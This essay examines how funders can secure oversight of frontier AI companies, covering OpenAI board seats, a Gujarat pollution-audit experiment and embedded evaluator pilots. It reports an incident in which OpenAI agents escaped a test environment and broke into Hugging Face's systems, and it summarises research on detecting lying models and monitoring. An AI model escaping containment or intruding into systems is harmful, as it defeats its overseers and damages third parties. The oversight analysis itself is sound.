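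The episode also showed how much a director depends on being told the truth. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, that Altman had falsely told her company lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. If an executive at her level could be misinformed about a safety review, an outside director who visited once a week had little chance of catching the falsehood. OpenAI's 2026 agreements with outside assessors are a different way of getting such information.

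### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have taken control of the company away from its non-profit. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states.

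Under the new terms, the non-profit can appoint and remove the company's directors and holds a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time. Its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general can meet the non-profit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year. They are entitled to 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight, and they can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreement.

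The attorneys general paid nothing for these rights. Very large investments depended on OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object, so they could withhold consent until they had the terms in writing. Open Philanthropy could withhold $10 million a year, but OpenAI was about to find richer backers, and Open Philanthropy had no legal authority over it after paying. Musk sued as an aggrieved donor, and a federal jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

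When the agreement took effect, the safety committee consisted of four part-time directors with no permanent staff, and a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan doubted that they would use their power to block a product worth billions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Open Philanthropy had listed Christiano among its conflicts of interest in 2017, and he went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Any influence he has now does not come from the grant.

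### Evidence of the seat's effect

The evidence is thin, and most of it comes from people close to the foundation. The insider says that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but can't say how much may legally be disclosed. Another person recalls a foundation employee saying that the board seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. A funder that signs such an agreement may learn a lot about a developer but be unable to show that the money was well spent.

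Karnofsky may have shaped two of OpenAI's public decisions. In 2018, while he was on the board, OpenAI published a charter promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building highly capable AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. The 2019 company structure put the charter ahead of investors' returns. But other people at OpenAI wanted similar things. In January 2018, Brockman was already urging his colleagues to put more effort into safety and to try to remain a non-profit. That month, Altman reported that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about a plan to raise money by selling a cryptocurrency. OpenAI dropped the plan, which Musk also opposed. Because Amodei, Christiano and the safety team were all pushing in the same direction, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which decisions would have been different without Karnofsky.

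Some evidence also suggests that the seat had limits. According to the press report Willison quotes, Amodei and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman before they left to form Anthropic, but they failed. Karnofsky was still a director then, but what he did is not publicly known, and his relationship with one of the people leaving would make any vote hard to interpret. When asked in 2022 about contracts that barred former OpenAI staff from criticising the company, he said he did not know whether OpenAI used them. Reporters revealed in 2024 that it did. He had served on the board for more than four years, apparently without learning of a practice that could keep safety concerns from reaching the public.

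### Buying shares instead

A funder who wants influence can also invest. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who pays for research on AI risk, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Investors get a say only if their shares carry votes or they negotiate other rights, and they lose it when they sell. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the early shareholders lost any say they had. Musk was also an early shareholder, but his investment evidently did not reassure him. By 2017 his colleagues at OpenAI described him as afraid that DeepMind's chief executive might create "an AGI dictatorship".

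A large enough investor can ask for control outright. In the 2017 talks about a for-profit OpenAI, Musk wanted the right to appoint four directors and said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, refused because letting one person overrule everyone else is dangerous if that person changes or was less well-meaning than he seemed. Any safety-minded investor would have to take that concern seriously.

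Small investors can lend a company their approval without gaining a vote. One person concerned about AI risk turned down an invitation to join Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. By 2025 it was planning a round at $170 billion. This person did not want to signal that another frontier company was a good idea or that its leaders were careful enough, and suspected that Anthropic had invited safety-minded people partly for their implied approval. Anthropic might instead have wanted their oversight, but the investors would have gone through a separate vehicle whose manager held all the votes. Other arrangements do pass votes on to individual investors.

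A critic of this decision replied that one small investment makes no difference to a company with many willing backers, and that an investor can always state publicly that the investment is not an endorsement. Others answered that early money is harder to replace than later money, and that safety-minded backers helped Anthropic attract its first staff. They also expected a company to exclude outspoken investors from later rounds.

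Owning shares also gives people a reason to keep quiet. Someone who bought at the $1 billion valuation could have made well over a hundred times their money, before allowing for dilution by later investors, and a law that slowed the company down would put much of that at risk. To limit such conflicts, OpenAI's 2019 rules required directors with a financial stake to be a minority and barred them from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Karnofsky's seat came without shares, which gave him more influence over those decisions than he would have had as a shareholder.

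A director who owns no shares can still have conflicts of interest. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy resigned from Anthropic's board because the role conflicted with his work at the foundation, including its policy advocacy. People from Open Philanthropy had now left the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic because of conflicts of interest. To keep its influence after a director leaves, a funder would need the right to name a replacement, which Open Philanthropy's published terms with OpenAI did not include.

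## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment in who pays the auditor

An outsider who can't get a useful say in a developer's decisions can pay for an audit instead, but the money is wasted if the auditor misreports its findings. Some of the best evidence on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 2009, economists and the state's pollution regulator began a randomised experiment there that changed how auditors got work and how they were paid.

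### The old system

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court because the state government had not stopped factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court required highly polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

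The rules required the board to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off teams that filed false reports, and barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the readings.

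Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits, complaining that the board had never done anything with them. In 2010 the court refused and told the board to act on the reports rather than let the data "collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### The experiment

The sample consisted of 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system in the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

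1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. They measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew this might happen but not when.
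4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To compare honesty under the two systems, the colleges also made unannounced repeat measurements at a sample of plants in both groups near the end of the second year. The results from plants under the old system never went to the regulator and did not affect anyone's pay. A final survey measured the plants' pollution about six months after the last audits.

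### What the auditors reported

The clearest sign of invented data was in the readings for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. For nearly three-quarters of plants, auditors reported readings just below the limit, which would not attract the regulator's attention.

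| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that put particulates at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between audit and repeat measurement | −0.30 standard deviations | about −0.09 |

A standard deviation here measures how widely the repeat measurements of a pollutant varied. One of the pollutants was biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen microbes use as they break down waste in water. For plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

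The new system did not end false reporting. Too many readings still fell just below the limit, although far fewer than before.

### What happened to the pollution

Pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they thought those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

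The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Plants in the cleaner three-quarters of the sample polluted about as much as before, and the dirtiest ones cut back. This fits how the board punished violations. An honest audit posed little risk to a plant slightly above the limit, because the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half. It did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

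Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The cost figure leaves out some of what plants spent to reduce pollution, and the benefits depend on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does.

### Which part of the reform mattered

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice and payment of the auditor away from the plant. But the improvement was not just due to better auditors joining the new system. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. A stricter same-firm comparison, which uses the repeat measurements to account for differences in actual pollution, gives a result in the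 same direction but is too imprecise to be conclusive.

The evidence on two parts of the new system is weaker. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. The researchers did not randomise this change, so something else happening at the same time could have contributed. The repeat measurements may also have had a separate effect. Late in the study, auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where the plant still chose and paid them. If that finding is right, spot checks can make auditors more honest even when the auditee pays.

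The sums also suggest that immediate pay was not the only motive. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visiting a plant and taking samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all. The most an auditor could gain from accuracy pay was 17,500 rupees, the difference between the top and bottom rates. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit would still have earned more by inventing the readings. Reporting had already improved in the first year, when accuracy earned nothing extra. Auditors probably feared that if a repeat measurement exposed them, the board would strike them off or they would lose future work.

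The parts also support each other. With a higher fee and no checks, an auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If there were checks but no random assignment, auditors could still attract clients by being known as lenient. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling has a reason to skip it. A funder who only takes over the auditor's bill therefore shouldn't expect the same results as in Gujarat.

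### Random inspections worked less well

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat alongside the first, on the regulator's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for some plants and chose the timing and targets of the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than inspections of plants that officials chose. Officials visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might make ten visits to the ones they expected to be dirtiest. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

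Randomly assigning auditors helped in the audit experiment because it stopped plants from picking a lenient one. But when inspections were random, the regulator spent much of its effort on plants that weren't the worst offenders. Officials still had poor information about how much each plant polluted, so honest audits could help them choose which plants to inspect.

### What Gujarat adopted

In 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements. They needed the High Court's consent, and the changes began only in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can. The plants pay the fixed fee themselves, whereas in the experiment the money came from outside. No second trial has tested whether this arrangement works as well as the original one.

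The board did not adopt the repeat measurements. As of 2019, according to 3ie, officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending a second team to the plants. A former official said that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". This may have been the most serious omission, because the fear of exposure seems to have mattered so much.

India's national auditor, CAG of India, later examined reports on 26 industrial sites, including power stations and refineries, from 2017 to 2019. Only six reports estimated total air pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong, according to *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG of India's 2022 report on Gujarat. Some readings in the reports also disagreed with the board's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. CAG of India concluded that missing data and the lack of public access defeated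 the scheme's purpose. The sample is small and mostly heavy industry, and it can't show whether the plants' auditors were lying or careless, but it suggests that the reformed scheme fell well short of the experiment.

The conflict of interest reappeared when Gujarat installed devices that continuously measure smokestack emissions. Plants in Surat chose and paid the devices' suppliers, and the board checked the devices and found that they recorded incorrect measurements, according to GlobalDev. The state later used such devices to run a market in pollution permits in Surat. In a randomised trial, plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants under ordinary regulation, according to J-PAL.

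Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the audit reform but did not adopt them. In 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules for environmental auditors. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for random assignment and bar auditors with ties to a project. But companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave fees to later government guidelines, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

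### The conditions behind the result

The reform relied on a legal requirement that plants be audited. A plant that disliked its assigned auditor could not lawfully go without one, and the penalty for filing no report was closure and the loss of water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the sample filed no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. The new system did not change that share. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh had no such requirement and no corps of auditors, which helps explain why the reform did not spread.

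It also needed something that two teams could measure independently. A college could sample the same chimney as the auditor and compare the two numbers. Auditors of carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their own emissions, have a harder task because they must judge how much carbon would have reached the atmosphere without the project. Here too, the project's developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites a study by Coglianese and Giles of 95 projects known to have greatly overstated their benefits. Of the auditors still active with Verra, the largest offset registry, 64% had approved at least one of these projects.

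Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that the study deliberately picked bad projects out of 2,485. That is a fair objection to using the 95 projects to estimate how often audits fail. The 64% figure does show that the failures weren't confined to a few rogue auditors, but the study had no comparison group of auditors who were paid differently, so it can't show that payment caused the failures. The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence that auditors' incentives distort their findings.

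Finally, the regulator could act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants in the study. It has since had to spread its staff more thinly. Gujarat abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018. In the twelve years to 2020, the number of industrial sites the regulator supervised under the main pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter.

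## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

The law required Gujarat's factories to admit an auditor, so changing who paid the auditor could change what the regulator learned. Most frontier AI companies face no comparable duty. An outside evaluator usually relies on the company's consent to test an unreleased model, and a funder can't compel that consent by paying the evaluator. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four evaluators show that a company can keep much of the control even when an evaluator refuses its money.

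### Who pays for the checks

Philanthropists, governments and the companies themselves all pay for outside checks of frontier models. Assessment organisations generally rely on a mix of donations and company payments, according to Brundage and colleagues, who estimate that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. In January 2026, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20.

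The only budget in their estimate is that of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI, its US counterpart, has far less.

METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, also takes no fee for itself or its staff in its current work at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

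Other evaluators do take company money. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay every outside assessor, in cash or in credits for using its models, and that some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. That rule excludes the crudest kind of pressure, but auditors in Gujarat skewed their readings even without a fee tied to the result, because they knew the plant could hire someone else.

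Free credits from an AI company save donors money, but the company can withdraw them. For this reason, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), treats credits differently from philanthropic grants. It counts a grant as the evaluator's own resource, because no AI company can withdraw it at will during the funded period, and counts credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

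Adan and colleagues applied this scheme to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by government institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing power, funding and model access needed to run them never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the scheme counts the ability to keep testing without a provider's approval as part of independence, but the cases are still informative. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK, staff of Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks and translated data into Kiswahili, but no document shows them running the models.

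A pooled fund can make an evaluator less dependent on any one company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has an AI Safety Fund that combines money from AI companies and philanthropists. In principle, an evaluator that criticises one contributor could still be funded from the others' contributions, as long as no contributor could veto a grant. A pool gives less protection to an evaluator whose findings embarrass all the companies.

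### What donors can't replace

If a developer provides $3 million of an evaluator's $10 million annual budget, it can threaten to withdraw 30% of that budget over a report it dislikes. A foundation can remove this threat by replacing the $3 million, but the developer can still refuse to share its next model before release. The evaluator could then spend its $10 million only on testing products that are already public. Donors might also lose interest in an evaluator that no company lets in, so losing access could eventually reduce its funding too.

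METR's record suggests that a developer's consent matters when outsiders can't download its models. Its list of assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 labels each one either a partnership or "no company involvement". All the assessments without company involvement were of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families that anyone can download. Every listed assessment of an OpenAI or Anthropic model was a partnership.

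Companies differ in how willing they are to work with outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found continuing relationships with evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, less public detail about Google DeepMind's, and a more variable record at Meta, Mistral and xAI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a general duty. Companies that sign it must get independent external evaluations, if they can find a qualified assessor. Signing is voluntary, and as of January 2026 neither Meta nor the Chinese developers had signed.

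Evaluators may not get good access even after a serious incident. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, on which METR published a report. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

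The company's consent also determines what the public can read. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to product releases, which helps an evaluator because a rushed launch can't cut the testing short.

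OpenAI's contracts in 2025 gave the company even more control. According to the excerpts it published, assessors needed written approval before publishing anything, and the contract's terms were confidential. An assessor bound by those terms could not have told readers of a favourable assessment what it had agreed to leave out.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies called for a more controlled pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), companies promised these evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Sam Altman made his pledge on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar one. By then the Hugging Face break-in had drawn wide attention to the risks.

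The pledges left the terms open, and evaluators tried to settle them before the companies did. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations that began in December 2025, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five parts:

1. Evaluators must be independent and have full editorial control. The company can't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
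2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them make their disagreements known.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company may redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
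4. The company must not retaliate against unflattering findings, for instance by suing, and evaluators need funding that will continue if they publish such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Sensitive data belonging to customers is an exception.

The letter does not forbid a company from paying its evaluator. A flat fee would satisfy the first condition, but a fee renegotiated every year would fail the fourth, because the company could decline to renew it. The letter names no mechanism for securing continued funding. A company could pay for several years in advance, or a donor could promise to replace the company's funding if it ended. Many of the signatories run organisations that would do the evaluating, so they have an interest in generous terms, but they also know best which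 restrictions hinder their work.

Four days after the letter, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors. They give the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible where a report would tell criminals about an unrepaired weakness, but it needs a deadline, or a company could delay an embarrassing finding by repairing the problem slowly.

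Embedded evaluators can come from for-profit companies as well as nonprofits. Goyal and colleagues cite Anthropic's September announcement of an embedded-evaluation partnership with Accenture, a large consulting company.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that makes software for studying the inner workings of AI models. The main known terms are:

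| Evaluator | Length and staff | Access | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Selected released and unreleased models, training records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power. Unclear whether it also pays a fee |
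| METR | Unclear | Saved versions of a model, test records and monitoring records from one large training run | Unclear | METR takes no payment for risk assessments |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, headcount undisclosed | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected internal tests and records | One report. OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information. No results on internal-only models | No fee. OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace |
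| Goodfire | Unclear | The inner workings of models, using Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |

The pilots broadly concern whether models behave as OpenAI intends and whether its safeguards would notice if they didn't.

The pilot is a large commitment for an organisation as small as Apollo. Six people working for four months is two person-years, compared with 18 person-days for the Hugging Face investigation. If Apollo still had the 15 to 20 staff it had in January, the pilot would occupy 30% to 40% of them. If OpenAI is paying no fee, Apollo must find other funding for the salaries of the staff checking OpenAI, though OpenAI could easily afford to pay them.

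Goodfire's role is the hardest to reconcile with the Forum's first condition. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it looks much like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders or investors value independence from OpenAI. Even so, helping a developer's researchers improve their models is a different job from telling the public whether the developer's claims are true, and one organisation may find it hard to do both.

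None of the evaluators appears to have the access that Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other.

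Conversations with staff matter because, as Von Arx put it, "They tell you what you're missing." If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would probably keep quiet. Mira Murati testified that Altman had misinformed her about a safety review. Problems like this show up in messages and private conversations, and seldom in the test records a company selects for an assessor.

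Apollo also has difficulty publishing what it learns from staff, because it needs either OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own independent evidence. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI won't confirm a point, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right. It can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

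These rights are a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts and give the evaluators some leverage, since a refusal now hurts a company's public reputation. Still, a reader who learns that redactions weakened a conclusion can't tell what the missing evidence would have shown. The grounds for redaction are also broader than the Forum's letter would allow. Transluce must consider requests to remove "other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees.

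The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models may matter more. A company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before selling it, and during that time the public would learn nothing from Transluce about its behaviour. The unredacted findings will go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can stop a release. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This meets the Forum's demand for direct contact with the board, although the committee started out with no permanent staff to investigate them.

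OpenAI answered its critics by pointing out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce both intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and he thinks it chose good partners, but he also considers the pilots a retreat from Altman's pledge. Short pilots are a reasonable way to discover what goes wrong when outsiders work with a company's most sensitive systems. But OpenAI has already gained credibility by announcing four evaluators, while the evaluators have only OpenAI's intention to rely on if they want more access next year. They could refuse to continue, but then the public would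 lose what access the evaluators have.

### What money can and can't substitute for

A funder can buy an evaluator computing power and pay for more tests, whereas only the developer can grant access to a model's internals. Goyal and colleagues ran experiments to see how far the first two can make up for the third. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources:

- Access ranged from a model's final answers to its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of calculation between question and answer.
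- Data was the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor.
- Compute was the size of the auditor's own network.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries generally reduced the auditor's error by 0.04 to 0.10 when its network was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need to inspect the model's internals.

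The second task was to catch a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by the chance that it would find a random dishonest response more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only final answers scored about 0.5 however much data or compute it had. An auditor with access to every hidden layer averaged about 0.7.

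Lie detection in large language models fell between these cases. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, an auditor scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing on average. But the detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie the auditor had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds.

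For a funder, the second task is the most worrying. If the developer may be misreporting what its model does, extra computing power won't help an evaluator who sees only final answers. Brundage and colleagues reach a related conclusion. They define four assurance levels for audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. They recommend the first level, roughly the best of current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

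When a question concerns only a model's outputs, a funder may get more from paying for thousands of extra queries than from a long dispute over access to the model's internals. The experiments are a rough guide to when this is true. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and "compute" meant the size of the auditor's network, which is a poor measure of the cost of testing a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues also did not test the value of interviews, internal documents or more time.

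### Whether companies change anything

A finding reduces risk only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence that companies do. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They judged that 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding.

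The 86% doesn't measure how often companies ignore evaluators, because a company may fix a problem quietly or announce a fix without crediting whoever found it. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154, they would have responded to 57% of the significant findings overall. A funder can't tell this case from one in which they did nothing about the 154.

The researchers traced some effect on government policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Evaluations can still shape public debate without leading directly to a rule. NPR links concern in the field about how fast AI might improve itself to a November 2026 METR report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research. Some people who share that concern are calling for new regulation.

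Before releasing a downloadable model, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst harm someone could do by retraining the model. It changed its method in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The reviewers persuaded OpenAI to change a test, which is easier than persuading a company to delay or alter a product.

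A funder or evaluator could ask for a written response of this kind as a condition of the work. Transluce's published terms for its pilot don't require OpenAI to respond to the findings or fix anything. The Belfer Center's researchers compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up.

### Whether the donors are independent

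In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that replacing company money with donations makes an evaluator independent. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities finance evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell were the companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the inspectors.

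Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another organisation Bak-Coleman discusses, previously advised OpenAI and worked for a philanthropic adviser. Other ties include Jaan Tallinn's early stakes in Anthropic and DeepMind, and the company board seats that two people from Open Philanthropy gave up.

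Evaluators reply mainly by pointing to their conflict-of-interest rules. METR refuses money from frontier companies and their employees. It also has a policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, that tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Transluce publishes an independence policy. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally restrict people from moving straight between a company and its assessor.

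Rules of this kind work well when an assessor owns shares in the company or hopes for a job there, but less well when a donor has invested in a competitor, because the assessor may have no personal stake to declare. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test to METR, arguing that a reasonable person might trust an assessment less after seeing the whole network of donors. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charities and that former employees have sold their shares, and he answers that he objects to the structure, whatever the individuals have done.

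He does not show that any donor changed a finding, and it isn't obvious which findings a donor would prefer. A donor with money in Anthropic might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI, while one who gives because AI seems dangerous might prefer an alarming report about either company. The oil comparison covers only the case where donors want the industry to look safe.

His argument is stronger as a warning about public trust, which can suffer even when the findings are accurate. Disclosure helps readers judge the ties but doesn't remove them. A more direct test would be to have a second team with different funders repeat a sample of an evaluator's work, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings. The company would have to give the second team access too.

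### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues suggest that business customers, as well as insurers, regulator-run funds and industry levies, could pay for audits, or that several of these payers could share the cost. They cite the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as a warning, but for now recommend only more research, not a particular way of funding audits. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and these organisations might receive the money.

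Insurers have an interest in accurate audit findings. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk charges too little and loses money on claims, so it has reason to hire a strict auditor. This incentive extends only to losses the policy covers. If an accident could cause $50 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $49.5 billion. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to make coverage a condition of selling to the state. Dattani, one of the paper's co-authors, co-founded an AI insurance company.

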